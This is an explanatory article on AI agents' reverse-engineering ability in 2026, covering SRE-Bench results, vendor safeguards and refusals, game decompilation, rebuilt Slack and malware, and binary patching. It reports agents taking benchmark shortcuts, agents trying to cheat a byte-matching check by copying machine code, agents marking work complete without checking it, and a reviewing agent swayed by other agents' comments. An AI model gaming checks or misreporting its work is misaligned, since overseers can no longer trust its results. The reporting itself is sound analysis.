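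The protections use 44 techniques, and Spence and colleagues know of no public implementation for more than half of them. Some keep most of the program encrypted while it runs, and others give misleading names to any text that remains readable. Many programs quit when they detect a debugger, but an analyst can remove the check. Here, the decryption key depends on the result of the check, so a program run under a debugger decrypts into nonsense without showing why. Spence and colleagues say that a determined analyst will always get through eventually, and that they aimed to make this take more effort.

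SRE-Bench's developers also ran agents on unfinished versions to look for shortcuts. In one, an agent found a hidden behaviour by searching the file for its name, which was still there as readable text. The developers removed the text and added an automatic check for similar leaks. Another shortcut was a malware clean-up tool that deleted data indiscriminately, so the grader now gives zero to any tool that alters data from before the infection.

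### Why the programs had to be new

Contamination is worse for a test of reverse engineering than for most other security tests. A model trained on an open-source program has an advantage even if it can't recall a particular flaw, because it can use the program's purpose to predict which parts to expect. An analyst with an unknown binary has to work that out. Quesma planted BinaryAudit's backdoors in well-known open-source programs, so a model could in principle spot code that didn't belong. Spence and colleagues found that 39 of the 48 programs in CREBench, a test on cryptographic code, were slightly altered open-source projects.

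To see how much this matters, they gave two models the same kind of job on three compressors, each compiled eight ways without protections. The table gives cost and time for GPT-5.6 Sol first, then for GPT-5.5.

| Compressor | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-5.5 | Cost per binary | Minutes per binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90, $1.60 | 4.5, 7 |
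| Public, with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19, $2.78 | 10, 11 |
| SRE-Bench's own | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $31.45, $24.37 | 95, 97 |

The small program was easy even though no model could have seen it before. The public program, a variant of the common tool gzip, was also easy, despite being real, deployed software. The two models' results differed only on the program that was both large and new. Spence and colleagues conclude that a test needs both properties.

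The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recognizing gzip, because SRE-Bench's compressor is also more complicated. It combines six modified compression algorithms with a custom error-correction scheme, and some of its archives contain deliberate damage that the agent's tool has to repair. Gzip might still have been easier for a model with no prior knowledge of it. Nobody has written a new compressor as long and as simple as gzip, which would be needed to measure the effect of recognition alone.

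Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the page for a test in which agents rebuild open-source programs, counters the concern about contamination by arguing that a model may have read a program's source without being able to reproduce it from memory. That is probably true, and it is compatible with the gzip result, because recognising a program and finding the 200 changed lines is easier than reproducing the rest from memory. Public availability doesn't guarantee success either. In CrackMeBench, GPT-5.5 did worse on the public puzzles than on the new ones, though the public ones were mostly harder.

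Spence and colleagues keep the binaries private and run other researchers' models on request. Their descriptions of the programs also leave out or replace identifying details, in case the paper ends up in training data. As a result, outsiders can't inspect a task to see whether it is fair.

### Results for the models that customers could use

In the public setting, Spence and colleagues tested eight models in the same simple agent program, with the companies' safeguards on. Each model ran at its highest reasoning effort for at most 500 steps and six hours per binary. Some runs produced nothing to grade because the model refused or reached its text limit.

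| Model | Binaries graded | Fully solved | Share of graded | Share of all 262 | Cost per binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 | 82.3% | 56.9% | $13.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 | 31.5% | 30.5% | $42.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 | 26.9% | 22.9% | $34.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 12.2% | $23.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 10 | 3.8% | 3.8% | $17.80 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.8% | $13.50 |
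| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 262 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.8% | $0.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0 | 0% | 0% | $26.60 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.2, the two models that anyone can download, solved almost nothing. Access to tools doesn't explain the differences between models. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the public leaderboard, notes that every agent had the same professional toolkit and that nearly all used its disassemblers and decompilers.

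Counting only complete solutions leaves out much partial success. On the 64 game binaries, GPT-5.6 Sol triggered an average of 3.5 of the six hidden behaviours but never all six, so its full-solve rate was zero. Across all graded binaries, it completed 61.4% of the tasks.

Spence and colleagues infer from these results that skill with source code does not necessarily carry over to binaries, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 do well on security tests that include the source. The scores are consistent with this but can't establish it, because SRE-Bench also differs from those tests in its programs and tasks. A direct test would be to give agents the source code of the same 19 programs, with the same six tasks for each, and measure how much the scores rose. If GPT-5.6 Sol still missed hidden behaviours in the game when given the source, compilation would not be the main obstacle.

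### The same models without safeguards or limits

The highest scores come from a second setting, which Spence and colleagues call unconstrained. It covered three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, each running in its developer's agent software without safeguards or spending limits. The internal tests consisted of 16,768 attempts and would have cost about $566,000 at customer prices.

The table gives the share of attempts that fully solved a binary, with each model at its maximum effort. The figures for each design are averages over the programming languages. A fifth model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol.

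| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File format | 99.6% | 99.6% | 93.8% | 99.6% |
| Network protocol | 94.5% | 89.8% | 94.1% | 98.4% |
| Firmware | 100% | 100% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Malware | 88.3% | 83.6% | 20.3% | 8.2% |
| Game | 68.4% | 53.5% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| All binaries, pass@1 | 88.0% | 82.1% | 55.8% | 53.9% |
| All binaries, pass@4 | 99.2% | 98.1% | 68.7% | 61.8% |

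GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 31.5% in the public setting to 55.8% here. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are a single model with different levels of safeguards (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026), rose from 26.9% to 53.9%. So in August, when GPT-5.6 Sol's score seemed to show how hard realistic reverse engineering was, the model could already solve more than half of the binaries on one attempt. Both models had almost mastered two of the four large groups, file formats and network protocols.

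Several conditions changed at once, so it is unclear which one made the difference. Refusals explain little for GPT-5.6 Sol, which received a grade on 254 of 262 binaries in the public setting. The 500-step limit doesn't explain much either, since the longest run that Vals AI lists for this model took 472 steps and most took fewer than 300. The companies' own agent software may have handled long sessions better.

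Comparisons between companies have to use the same setting too. OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 88.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 12.5%, but only the Opus 5 figure is from the public setting. The gap in the public setting is still large, at 82.3% against 12.5% of graded binaries, though refusals removed many of the harder binaries from Astra's total.

Astra therefore outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in both settings, and almost all of its gain in the unconstrained setting came from the malware and the game. Astra also needed far fewer tokens. At its lowest effort, it solved 52.3% of binaries on one attempt, using about 21,000 tokens per attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 242,000 to reach 55.8%.

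Each model solved far more of the benchmark at higher effort. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% at medium effort and 55.8% at maximum, and Astra went from 52.3% at low effort to 88.0%. Vals AI observes, however, that spending more on a binary "does not buy points". The findings are compatible because Vals AI compares different binaries, and an agent spends most on those it finds hardest. Comparing effort levels on the same binaries better shows what extra computation achieves.

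### Which tasks stayed hard

The order of the designs fits the suggestion from early 2026 that agents do best when they can check their own answers. An agent working on the file format has the compressor, so it can compress any file, run its own decompressor on the result and see whether the original comes back. A protocol server or a device also responds differently to right and wrong messages. The hidden behaviours in the game produce no message, sound or other noticeable sign, so an agent that thinks it has found one can't confirm it by playing and has to rely on its reading of the code.

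Other differences could also explain the low scores on the game. Some hidden behaviours depend on information scattered across the program, and the designers added decoys that look like hidden behaviours. Even so, Astra failed mostly on games, which accounted for 81 of its 126 failed attempts, while file formats accounted for one. All the binaries that Astra or Opus 5.5 never solved were games.

Program size alone no longer seems to be much of an obstacle at this scale. The file-format programs are 12,000 to 21,000 lines long, and both models solved them nearly every time. Rust and Go compilers add supporting code that may have slowed agents in CrackMeBench, but Astra did better on the network protocol in those languages than in C. It did much worse on the Rust game (35.9%) than on the C game (90.6%), so language can still matter on hard tasks.

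Some failures on the malware tasks came from misreading the instructions. When Spence and colleagues added one sentence to Anthropic's version of the test explaining how the grader judged a clean-up, Opus 5.5's overall pass@1 rose from 76.3% to 82.1%. If the whole gain came from the malware tasks, its success rate on them rose from about 60% to 84%. Mythos 5.1's overall score rose only from 53.3% to 53.9%, so the wording was not the main cause of its failures.

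### Removed symbols and added protections

Tests of the early language models had not settled how much models depend on the names in a program. In the public setting, removing symbols cut the scores of the four weakest models by 50 to 71%. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 lost 10 to 15%, and Astra had no measurable loss. Optimisation, which makes code harder for people to follow, hardly affected the scores of the four strongest models but lowered those of the weaker ones by 17 to 41%.

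Optimisation had little effect on the agents' performance, which Columbia DAPLab took as a sign that they matched patterns instead of reasoning about what the code meant. The weak models' dependence on names supports that interpretation in their case. It doesn't fit Astra, whose score didn't change when both the names and the unoptimised layout were removed. The benchmark also doesn't show that models rely on names more than people do, since no people took the test with and without symbols.

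Protections had the largest effect in the public setting. The team compiled binaries in the same way with and without protections, and each score is the average number of tasks completed out of six. With protections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 4.69 to 2.50, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 5.33, the second-best score on unprotected binaries, to 0.32. Astra's score fell by 0.10.

Claude Fable 5.1's collapse probably reflects the test conditions more than the model's ability. In the unconstrained setting, Mythos 5.1, the same model, solved 53.9% of the unprotected binaries and between 50% and 53% under each of the eight combinations of protections. The first figure includes some easier ways of compiling the programs, but that can't hide a collapse. Something other than an inability to deal with the protections therefore stopped Fable 5.1, perhaps its safeguards or the simple agent program.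 GPT-5.6 Sol did score lower on protected binaries in both settings. In the unconstrained setting, it fell from 63.5% on unprotected binaries to an average of about 47% on protected ones.

Protections still made the work more expensive, which was all their designers had promised. In the public setting, Astra spent $2.15 per completed task on unprotected binaries and $3.18 on protected ones, or 1.5 times as much. GPT-5.6 Sol spent $6.52 and $22.39, or 3.4 times as much. Weaker models spent 9 to 35 times as much on protected binaries, though the highest figures rest on a handful of completed tasks. For a company that relies on protections to keep its code private, a 50% increase on a job costing a few dollars is not much of a deterrent.

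Spence and colleagues also tried a protection aimed only at AI, a notice in which they asked the reader to decline to reverse engineer the program. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed it in one reasoning step. In one version, the notice helped the agent because the code that displayed it led to the protected part of the program. The team left the notice switched off in the benchmark.

### How reliable Astra was

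Astra's pass@4 of 99.2% means it solved 260 of 262 binaries at least once in four attempts. Spence and colleagues give the full breakdown for Astra at maximum effort.

| Successful attempts out of four | Binaries |
|---|---|
| 4 | 191 |
| 3 | 33 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 0 | 2 |

Astra therefore solved 191 of 262 binaries, or 73%, on all four attempts. This figure is closer to the usual meaning of reliable work than pass@1 or pass@4 is.

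Astra's failures clustered on a minority of binaries. If it had had an 88% chance of solving each binary on every attempt, it would have solved about 60% of them in all four attempts (0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60), but it solved 73%. Clustering is better than an even spread for a user who knows which kinds of program cause trouble, and games are the obvious candidates.

But the 73% also overstates how many binaries Astra would solve every time, because four successes are too few to establish that. A model with an 84% chance of solving a binary would still solve it four times in a row about half the time. Li and colleagues ran each of their office tasks 20 times, and doing the same here would surely reduce the number of binaries with a perfect record.

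Astra produced both right and wrong answers on 69 binaries, where 158 of its 276 attempts were right. The benchmark's private grader identified the right ones. A user without the grader who picked one of the four answers at random would be right on 88.0% of all binaries, the same as with a single attempt, while a user who always picked correctly would reach 99.2%. The practical value of repeated attempts depends on where a real selection method would fall between these two figures. Spence and colleagues didn't test such a method, but they suggest doing so by making the agent commit to one of its four answers before any of them are graded.

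For some tasks the choice should be easy, because anyone can run four decompressors on a file and keep the one that restores it. But for a hidden behaviour in the game, the user gets no feedback, just as the agent got none.

### Refusals

Customers could not use the version of Astra that scored 88.0%. OpenAI judged that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws had reached "Critical", a level in the company's safety framework, so it strengthened the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company can also make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

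In the public setting, Astra produced no gradable result on 81 of the 262 binaries, mostly because of refusals. Oddly, it got no grade on any of the 64 games or six firmware binaries, but got one on at least 53 of the 64 malware binaries. The malware task may have looked defensive because it asks for a clean-up tool, although analysing a dungeon game also poses little risk.

This also makes the public score of 82.3% hard to compare with the 88.0%. The public score leaves out the games, Astra's worst group. On the three remaining designs, Astra solved 94.1% of attempts in the unconstrained setting, so the public version scored about 12 percentage points lower on similar work even when it didn't refuse. Most of the shortfall came from network protocols, where it completed an average of 4.84 of the six tasks. It completed every task on every graded file-format binary.

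If refusals count as failures, the released Astra solved 149 of 262 binaries, or 57%. This figure is more useful than the 88.0% to a security team deciding whether to rely on the product, though the 88.0% is a better measure of what AI can do.

OpenAI said at launch that customers could use Astra for code review and patching, but that the model would refuse more advanced work such as writing demonstration attacks. It acknowledged that its checks could interrupt legitimate defensive work. Through a programme called Daybreak, OpenAI planned to loosen the safeguards within weeks for defenders doing tasks such as malware analysis. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), that access was for vetted security teams.

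Anthropic set similar limits. It lets all users of Claude Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, and reserves the more permissive Mythos 5.1 for vetted people and organisations. It accepted that Fable 5.1's filters would block some harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider safety margin for that model too, while the company works to reduce false alarms. The companies can reverse these choices at any time, so refusals affect when a given analyst can use AI for this work more than when AI becomes capable of it.

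### The claim to be "the next challenge"

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, by Spence and colleagues, does not predict when agents will meet its challenge, so there is no forecast to score. The August results suggested that reliable reverse engineering was some way off, but that conclusion proved wrong almost immediately.

The revised paper keeps its title and the statement that most leading agents still struggle. It also reports Astra's near-perfect pass@4 and identifies choosing the right answer as the important remaining problem. The original framing now holds only for weaker models and for what the public can access. As a description of the best AI, it was outdated within a few weeks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's unconstrained scores suggest that it was already too pessimistic when the benchmark came out.

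The inference about source code has also weakened. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on both SRE-Bench and OpenAI's tests of attacks on known flaws. This makes it harder to treat binaries as a separate problem that progress elsewhere wouldn't affect, though a comparison of two models from one company doesn't show that the skills always improve together.

The 262 binaries provide limited evidence about performance beyond SRE-Bench because they are versions of only 19 programs, which follow five designs. The game, for example, behaves identically in all four languages. A different choice of designs could change the score considerably. Astra's pass@1 was 68.4% on the game alone and would have been 94.3% without it. Adding more versions of the same programs would not reduce this uncertainty.

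The programs are also small compared with much commercial software, which can run to hundreds of thousands or millions of lines. Spence and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the cost of writing new programs rises steeply with their size. The difference between results on the 1,100-line compressor and the full one shows how badly small programs can mislead, and results on the full-size programs could be just as misleading about larger software. Tests on real products, which researchers also attempted that autumn, avoid the cost of writing new programs but reintroduce contamination.

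The paper and its appendices include no human baseline. Each program has a reference solution that earns full marks, which proves that the tasks are possible, but its writers could see the design. Nobody measured how long an expert new to a program would need, or how many of the six tasks that expert would complete. Astra averaged 18 minutes per graded binary in the public setting, while the jobs that Votipka and colleagues studied took people from several hours to weeks. It would be surprising if an expert could work through one of these programs in 18 minutes. It is unknown whether an expert with a few weeks would solve more than 88% of them, or more of the games.

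SRE-Bench also leaves out half of the work this subject covers. Its agents write decompressors, clients and clean-up tools, which are all new programs that run beside the original. No task requires an agent to change the binary itself while keeping the rest of it working.

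## Autumn 2026: rebuilding and modifying real software

In the autumn of 2026, hobbyists and at least one security company used agents on software that had shipped. Most of them rebuilt a program's source code instead of editing its binary. Rebuilding can replace binary patching, since a programmer with working source can change it and compile a new version. But it is a much bigger job, because every function in the rebuilt program has to be correct, while a patch may change only one or two. If each function independently had a 99.9% chance of being correct, a program with 1,000 functions would have a 37% chance of containing no mistakes.

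### A first-person shooter in three months

Maurice Heumann, a programmer, spent three months using AI agents to reconstruct a first-person shooter. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) doesn't name the game, but *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* (Tom's Hardware) identifies it as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, from 2009. He wanted readable C++ source that compiled and reproduced the game accurately. The agents ran mostly on Claude Sonnet 5 and read the binary through IDA.

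In the first month, three agents reconstructed code and a fourth reviewed it. They covered about 80% of the game, which launched, displayed its main menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable but wrong, although Heumann and his helpers had taken these results as a sign that it was good. The agents had given functions the wrong inputs, types and record layouts, and had invented or dropped logic. They had also replaced simple reads of the game's settings with table lookups that were orders of magnitude slower.

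Heumann blames the lack of a definition of "correct". His goals at that stage included modernising the game, so the reviewing agent could treat a departure from the original as an improvement. It also accepted the justifications the other agents wrote in their comments, without checking them against the binary. Heumann compares this to an accidental prompt injection, in which text a model is supposed to examine ends up steering it.

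He then postponed the modernisation and added an automatic check of each function against the original. By October, according to Tom's Hardware, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte. Heumann estimated that the project had used 600 to 700 billion tokens, at a cost of about €1,200 with subscriptions. He estimated that it would have cost $200,000 to $250,000 otherwise, presumably at pay-per-use prices. He also wrote that the game was fully playable, but that is weaker evidence than the 83% match because the game had already been loading maps when much of its code was wrong.

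### What a byte-for-byte match proves

Hobbyists call this method matching decompilation. They write source code for a function, compile it with the original developers' compiler and settings, and compare the resulting bytes with those in the shipped program. Willison (2025) quotes a definition by the hobbyist Chris Lewis that requires even the registers and the order of the instructions to match.

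The test is well suited to catching the errors of Heumann's first month. If an agent places a player's health four bytes too late in a record, the instruction that reads it will contain the wrong distance. A wrong type often leads the compiler to choose a different instruction, and invented or missing logic changes the number of instructions. If the agent writes a table lookup where the original has a simple read, the result would not come close to matching. The comparison requires no human judgement, so an agent can repeat it for hours unattended, which TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* gives as the main reason that AI does so well at this work.

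A function that compiles to the same bytes behaves like the original, as long as the functions and data it refers to are also right. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a compiler may use different registers for equivalent source code. Many of the 16% of the shooter's functions that are present but don't match may therefore work correctly. But the 83% of functions that match may make up less than 83% of the code, because longer functions have more places where a mismatch can occur.

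A match also doesn't show that the source is good to work with, since a function can match even if every name in it is misleading. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis warns against writing odd code just to trigger a compiler quirk. He prefers code that a developer of the period could plausibly have written, partly because later functions can then share its helper functions and record layouts. Sharing these would also help anyone who plans to modify the game.

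At first, Heumann's agents tried to cheat the check, according to Tom's Hardware. An agent could pass a test that checks only the final bytes by, for example, copying the original machine instructions into the new source without reconstructing anything. Such a test therefore also needs a rule about what counts as source code.

People decided what the agents in this project should aim for and how to check it, but did little of the decompiling themselves. They also had to keep the agents on task, because agents left alone sometimes moved to a new function before finishing the last one, or marked work as complete without checking it thoroughly. Heumann's group wrote a document of instructions, spent a lot of time refining it, and had a scheduled job tell the agents to reread it every hour. Heumann says this worked well until the end of the project.

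### Other games

Progress on Lewis's own project, the 1999 Nintendo 64 game Snowboard Kids 2, became about 20 times as fast when Lewis switched to running Claude Code without supervision. In a chart reproduced by Willison, the share of code matched rose from 20% to 25% between 3 September and 17 November 2025, and then to 45% by 2 December. The faster pace was unlikely to last, because a script always chose the function that looked simplest, leaving the harder ones for later.

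The agents had instructions to give up on a function after about ten attempts without progress and add it to a list of difficult ones. Lewis reports in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* that the stronger Opus model later matched five of seven functions on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. The sample is small, but the result suggests that many functions on such a list are difficult only for a particular model.

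Reverse-engineering projects for several better-known games, including GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo, also made progress in the autumn of 2026. They are weaker evidence about AI because, as TechSpot notes, many of them built on five or six years of work by volunteers and used AI largely to finish the last part. Heumann's project is stronger evidence because his agents, eventually 17 of them, started from the compiled game, according to TechSpot. Contamination may still have helped them, since the game's engine descends from that of Quake III Arena, whose source code has been public since 2005, and the models had probably seen code related to parts of the game.

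Byte matching works only if the new source is meant for the original compiler. Astbury (*From 8086 to AI*, 2026) used GitHub Copilot to recreate the shooter Xenon 2 in JavaScript, starting from a DOS program of 123,496 bytes and its graphics and level files. JavaScript can't compile to the same DOS program, so the two versions can be compared only by their behavior. The result is playable in a browser, but a difference that appears only in rare situations could easily go unnoticed. Astbury also stresses that the conversion wasn't automatic.

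The nearest thing to a human baseline for these projects comes from the pseudonymous administrator of decomp.dev, a website that tracked game decompilations. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the administrator closed the site in October. The administrator wrote that a moderately sized game had previously taken several active contributors years, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra had made the work much faster. If that is right, Heumann's three months was far less time than a team of volunteers would have needed. But volunteers work in their spare time and the projects differ in size, so the comparison can't give a reliable ratio.

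In the site's statement, the administrator credited the faster pace to AI combined with guidance, human input and code review, and did not say that AI could do the work alone. The administrator said the site was closing because its community had collapsed, as people had begun using AI to finish other people's projects without contributing to them.

### Intezer's copies of Slack, Finder and a backdoor

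In November 2026 the security company Intezer used agents to rebuild source code for the messaging app Slack, Apple's file manager Finder, and a sample of the TinyTurla-NG backdoor. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* that Intezer counted a rebuild as successful only if the code was maintainable, resembled what a human programmer would write, and behaved identically to the original. The code also had to compile only from what the agents had written, without bundled third-party libraries. That last requirement should exclude copied machine code, which a byte comparison alone would accept.

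Intezer published detailed measurements for the backdoor, which it considered the hardest of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol made the engineering decisions, and the agents wrote about 3,100 lines of source.

| | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Size in bytes | 291,840 | 296,960 |
| Functions | 1,041 | 1,072 |

BinDiff, a tool that compares the structure of two binaries, paired 1,034 of the original functions with rebuilt ones and rated the programs 92.8% similar. Intezer's researchers cautioned that this score describes only the program's structure. A changed number or a reversed comparison can alter what a function does while leaving its structure almost intact.

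To check behaviour, Intezer's system translated each original function and its rebuilt version into a more readable form and compared the two. This can catch errors that a structural comparison misses, and it tolerates harmless differences that would fail a byte-for-byte test. However, it depends on an accurate translation and on a comparison that separates harmless differences from ones that matter. Zorz describes no test in which Intezer ran both versions on the same inputs and compared their behaviour.

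There is much less evidence for Slack. The rebuilt app ran well enough for the team to add a feature that uses a small local model to suggest text as the user types, so the source could be extended in at least one place. That is little evidence that the rest of the app behaved like the original, and Zorz gives no test results for that. Slack's server isn't available to download, so the agents also built a compatible one, guided by Slack's documentation and the real app's network traffic. If the agents misunderstood part of how Slack communicates, their app and server could share the mistake and still work together.

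Slack is also a poor example of a compiled program, because Claude worked on its minified client code, which is JavaScript with names shortened and spacing removed. This code is unpleasant to read and has more than 500,000 functions, most of them from third-party libraries, but reading it doesn't require interpreting machine instructions. Finder, a 25.8-megabyte executable, is a better test of reverse engineering. Intezer's copy of Finder still has gaps in how it handles online-only files, their sync status, and actions that depend on other parts of macOS.

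Intezer did not publish how long the work took or what it cost, so nobody can compare it with the time an expert would need. It recommends that companies obfuscate code they want to keep private, and says this makes the work harder for agents. In SRE-Bench, protections raised Astra's cost per completed task by only 50%.

### How widely the tools spread

By October 2026, people with no background in reverse engineering could set up an agent to attempt it. Reverse Engineer Anything, a free project, connects coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to Ghidra, IDA and the similar tool Hopper. The project had over 200,000 stars on GitHub, according to InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026). Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval, so the count measures interest rather than successful use.

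The project's own results are modest. Botmonster Tech's *Reverse Engineer Anything lets your AI agent read any app* (2026) reports that the project rebuilt one function of a 1996 game byte for byte. In a test on a simple app, an ordinary agent working only from screenshots did almost as well as the project did. An agent may be able to copy a simple app just by watching it run, so a working copy is not always evidence of reverse engineering.

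*Reverse-engineer your first video game with local AI* (Geudens, 2026) is a hobby guide to what a beginner could attempt with a model running on a home computer. It has an agent trace how the 1995 game Tyrian handles its weapons, replace the starting weapon and check which files changed. This is a real modification, and the player sees at once whether it worked. But it swaps one piece of game data for another, and the model may have seen the public source code of OpenTyrian, the version used.

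### Reported failures, and those that nobody reports

The most instructive failure in these accounts came in the shooter's first month, when agents produced readable but incorrect code and another agent approved it. Grabowski and colleagues saw a similar error in BinaryAudit, where a model explained away a backdoor with a plausible story. The reviewing agent didn't catch the shooter's errors because it, too, judged the code by whether it seemed plausible.

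Lewis found that the rule to give up after ten attempts only partly kept agents from wasting tokens on functions they could not match. He also had agents save each success immediately, in case a later step damaged the working environment. The administrator of decomp.dev complained that people were racing to release "half-baked, barely-functional" versions of games that others were still carefully decompiling.

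These accounts come mostly from projects that eventually succeeded. People who spend a month on a program and fail seldom write about it, so the published cases can't show how often attempts succeed. Lewis's list of difficult functions is useful partly because it is a rare record of failures. Legal pressure may also hide some successes. Heumann removed two earlier posts about his project and hints that a company was responsible.

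The choice of programs also favours AI. Popular old games have enthusiasts who know them well, and often a known compiler that makes byte matching possible. A factory that has lost the source code for its control software may have neither. It may also want to patch a single fault without replacing the whole program.

### Direct tests of binary patching

Public tests of AI repair mostly use source code, where the results are good. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a 2026 survey, cites a system called PatchAgent that repaired over 90% of 178 real flaws.

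The survey also cites a finding that leading agents are notably better at patching than at writing attacks. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) explains that each patching system in AIxCC received the source code, an input that triggered the flaw, and scripts that tested whether the program still worked. Someone patching an unfamiliar binary may have only the triggering input.

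The most direct evidence on binaries comes from *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (Chacón Sartori, November 2026), which tested whether six models could make changes to small compiled programs, such as a different threshold, a reversed condition or a guard against division by zero. The models saw the whole file as ones and zeros and had to answer with replacement bytes. They had one attempt, no tools and no way to run the result. Five to eight hidden tests then checked both the new behaviour and the old behaviour that was supposed to stay the same.

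Each of the 100 tasks came in ten versions. The versions differed in how much of the source code they revealed, and half also included a disassembler's listing of the instructions. The last column covers only the tasks that required new logic.

| Model | Solved from the bits alone | Solved with the listing | New logic, with the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 99.6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 48% | 98% | 98% |
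| gpt-oss-120b | 18% | 38% | 3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9% | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14% | 22% | 1% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 5% | 18% | 1% |

An engineer without source code would normally have the listing. In that condition, Opus 5.5 solved all 100 tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 96. Across all the versions with the listing, a solved task cost an average of about six cents with Opus 5.5 and about one cent with DeepSeek.

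Opus 5.5 failed 11 of its 1,000 runs, and eight of those failures involved the distinction between signed and unsigned numbers, which also complicated the one-byte repair of a length check. Suppose a program rejects numbers above 65 and should now also reject those below 16. A compiler can do both with one comparison, by subtracting 16 and checking whether the result is above 49. Numbers below 16 give a negative result, which an unsigned comparison treats as a very large positive number and rejects. Opus 5.5 wrote the subtraction and the new limit correctly but kept the original signed comparison instruction, which differs from the unsigned version by a single bit, so numbers below 16 still got through.

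When Chacón Sartori repeated these tasks, the model succeeded in 17 of 60 runs, counting the original ones, and made the same mistake in the other 43. It never made this mistake when it had the listing. An agent that could run its patch would probably have noticed the problem too, since trying one number below 16 would expose it.

Edits rarely failed only because they damaged the rest of the program. An edit produced the new behaviour but broke something old in just 37 of the 6,000 runs. But among the failed runs that reached the tests, more than half broke some old behaviour, usually along with another error. The tests could also miss damage that would matter in a larger program. When asked to reverse a decision in the program, one model instead swapped the two messages that the program printed. The edit passed, but if another part of the program had used the same messages, it would have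 printed the wrong ones.

The programs were very small, with 10 to 15 lines of C plus a 28-line support file, and each compiled to about 1.5 kilobytes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 98% of these tasks with the listing but fully solved only two of the 262 binaries in SRE-Bench's public setting, which shows how much program size matters. The 100 tasks also come from only 20 kinds of change, each altering one line of source, whereas the median security fix changes seven, according to an earlier finding cited by Chacón Sartori.

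Space for new code was also unusually easy to find. The compiler left unused bytes after each function, and in 34 of the 35 tasks that needed new logic, the reference solution put some of the new code there. The programs were for ARM processors and used only four-byte instructions, so replacing one instruction never shifted the next. The models therefore didn't have to make room for new code, which the Equation Editor repair had required.

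Dai and colleagues used real flaws and larger programs in their patching experiment, but they gave the models the faulty function and the fix in source form. Chacón Sartori told the models exactly what behaviour to change. Neither experiment required a model to start from a fault report, find the cause in a large binary and decide what the program should do instead.

### No comparison with experts' patches

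No published test appears to compare AI patches for binaries with patches that experts made for the same flaws. SRE-Bench has no patching task, and neither of the two patching experiments used expert patches as a standard. Chacón Sartori compared the models' edits with the compiler's output. Opus 5.5 often changed fewer bytes than the compiler did, which could help where a patch has to be small but doesn't necessarily make the patch safer.

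Without that comparison, even a high success rate is hard to judge, because experts' repairs fail too. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists incomplete security fixes in well-known Python software, including the image library Pillow and the web framework Django. Those were fixes to source code, which is easier to repair than compiled code. Nobody has published how often experts or agents leave a fault behind or break something when they patch binaries. An agent that did so in 2% of patches would be better than experts who did so in 5%, but far from matching experts who did so in 0.1%.

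A useful comparison would give experts and agents the same stripped binaries and fault reports, and let both use their normal tools. Hidden tests would have to cover features far from the fault and other ways of triggering it, since a test of the reported flaw alone would have missed most of the Equation Editor repair. It would also have to record how long each side spent on testing, because an agent that writes a patch for six cents saves little if an engineer still needs months to approve it, and DARPA's plans for Assured Micropatching suggest that testing takes much of the time.

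## When search can replace understanding

The automated systems of 2016 patched programs without working out what those programs were for, and AI agents still do part of their work by trial and error. If an automatic checker rejects the wrong attempts, a system may find the right one without understanding why it works. This matters for forecasting because the price of computing is easier to project than an AI's understanding of programs.

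### The case for search

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, security researcher Heelan (2026) argues that attackers' capacity will soon depend on their "token throughput over time" rather than on how many hackers they employ. Heelan had agents write attacks on a previously unknown flaw in a small JavaScript interpreter. As the tasks got harder, using more tokens kept producing solutions, and Heelan reached the limit of the budget before the limit of the models' ability. Heelan thinks the same will happen wherever an agent can explore possible solutions on its own and a fast, accurate, automated checker can judge them.

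The AI researcher Jason Wei claims more generally, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Developers can use a good checker to train the model as well as to check its answers.

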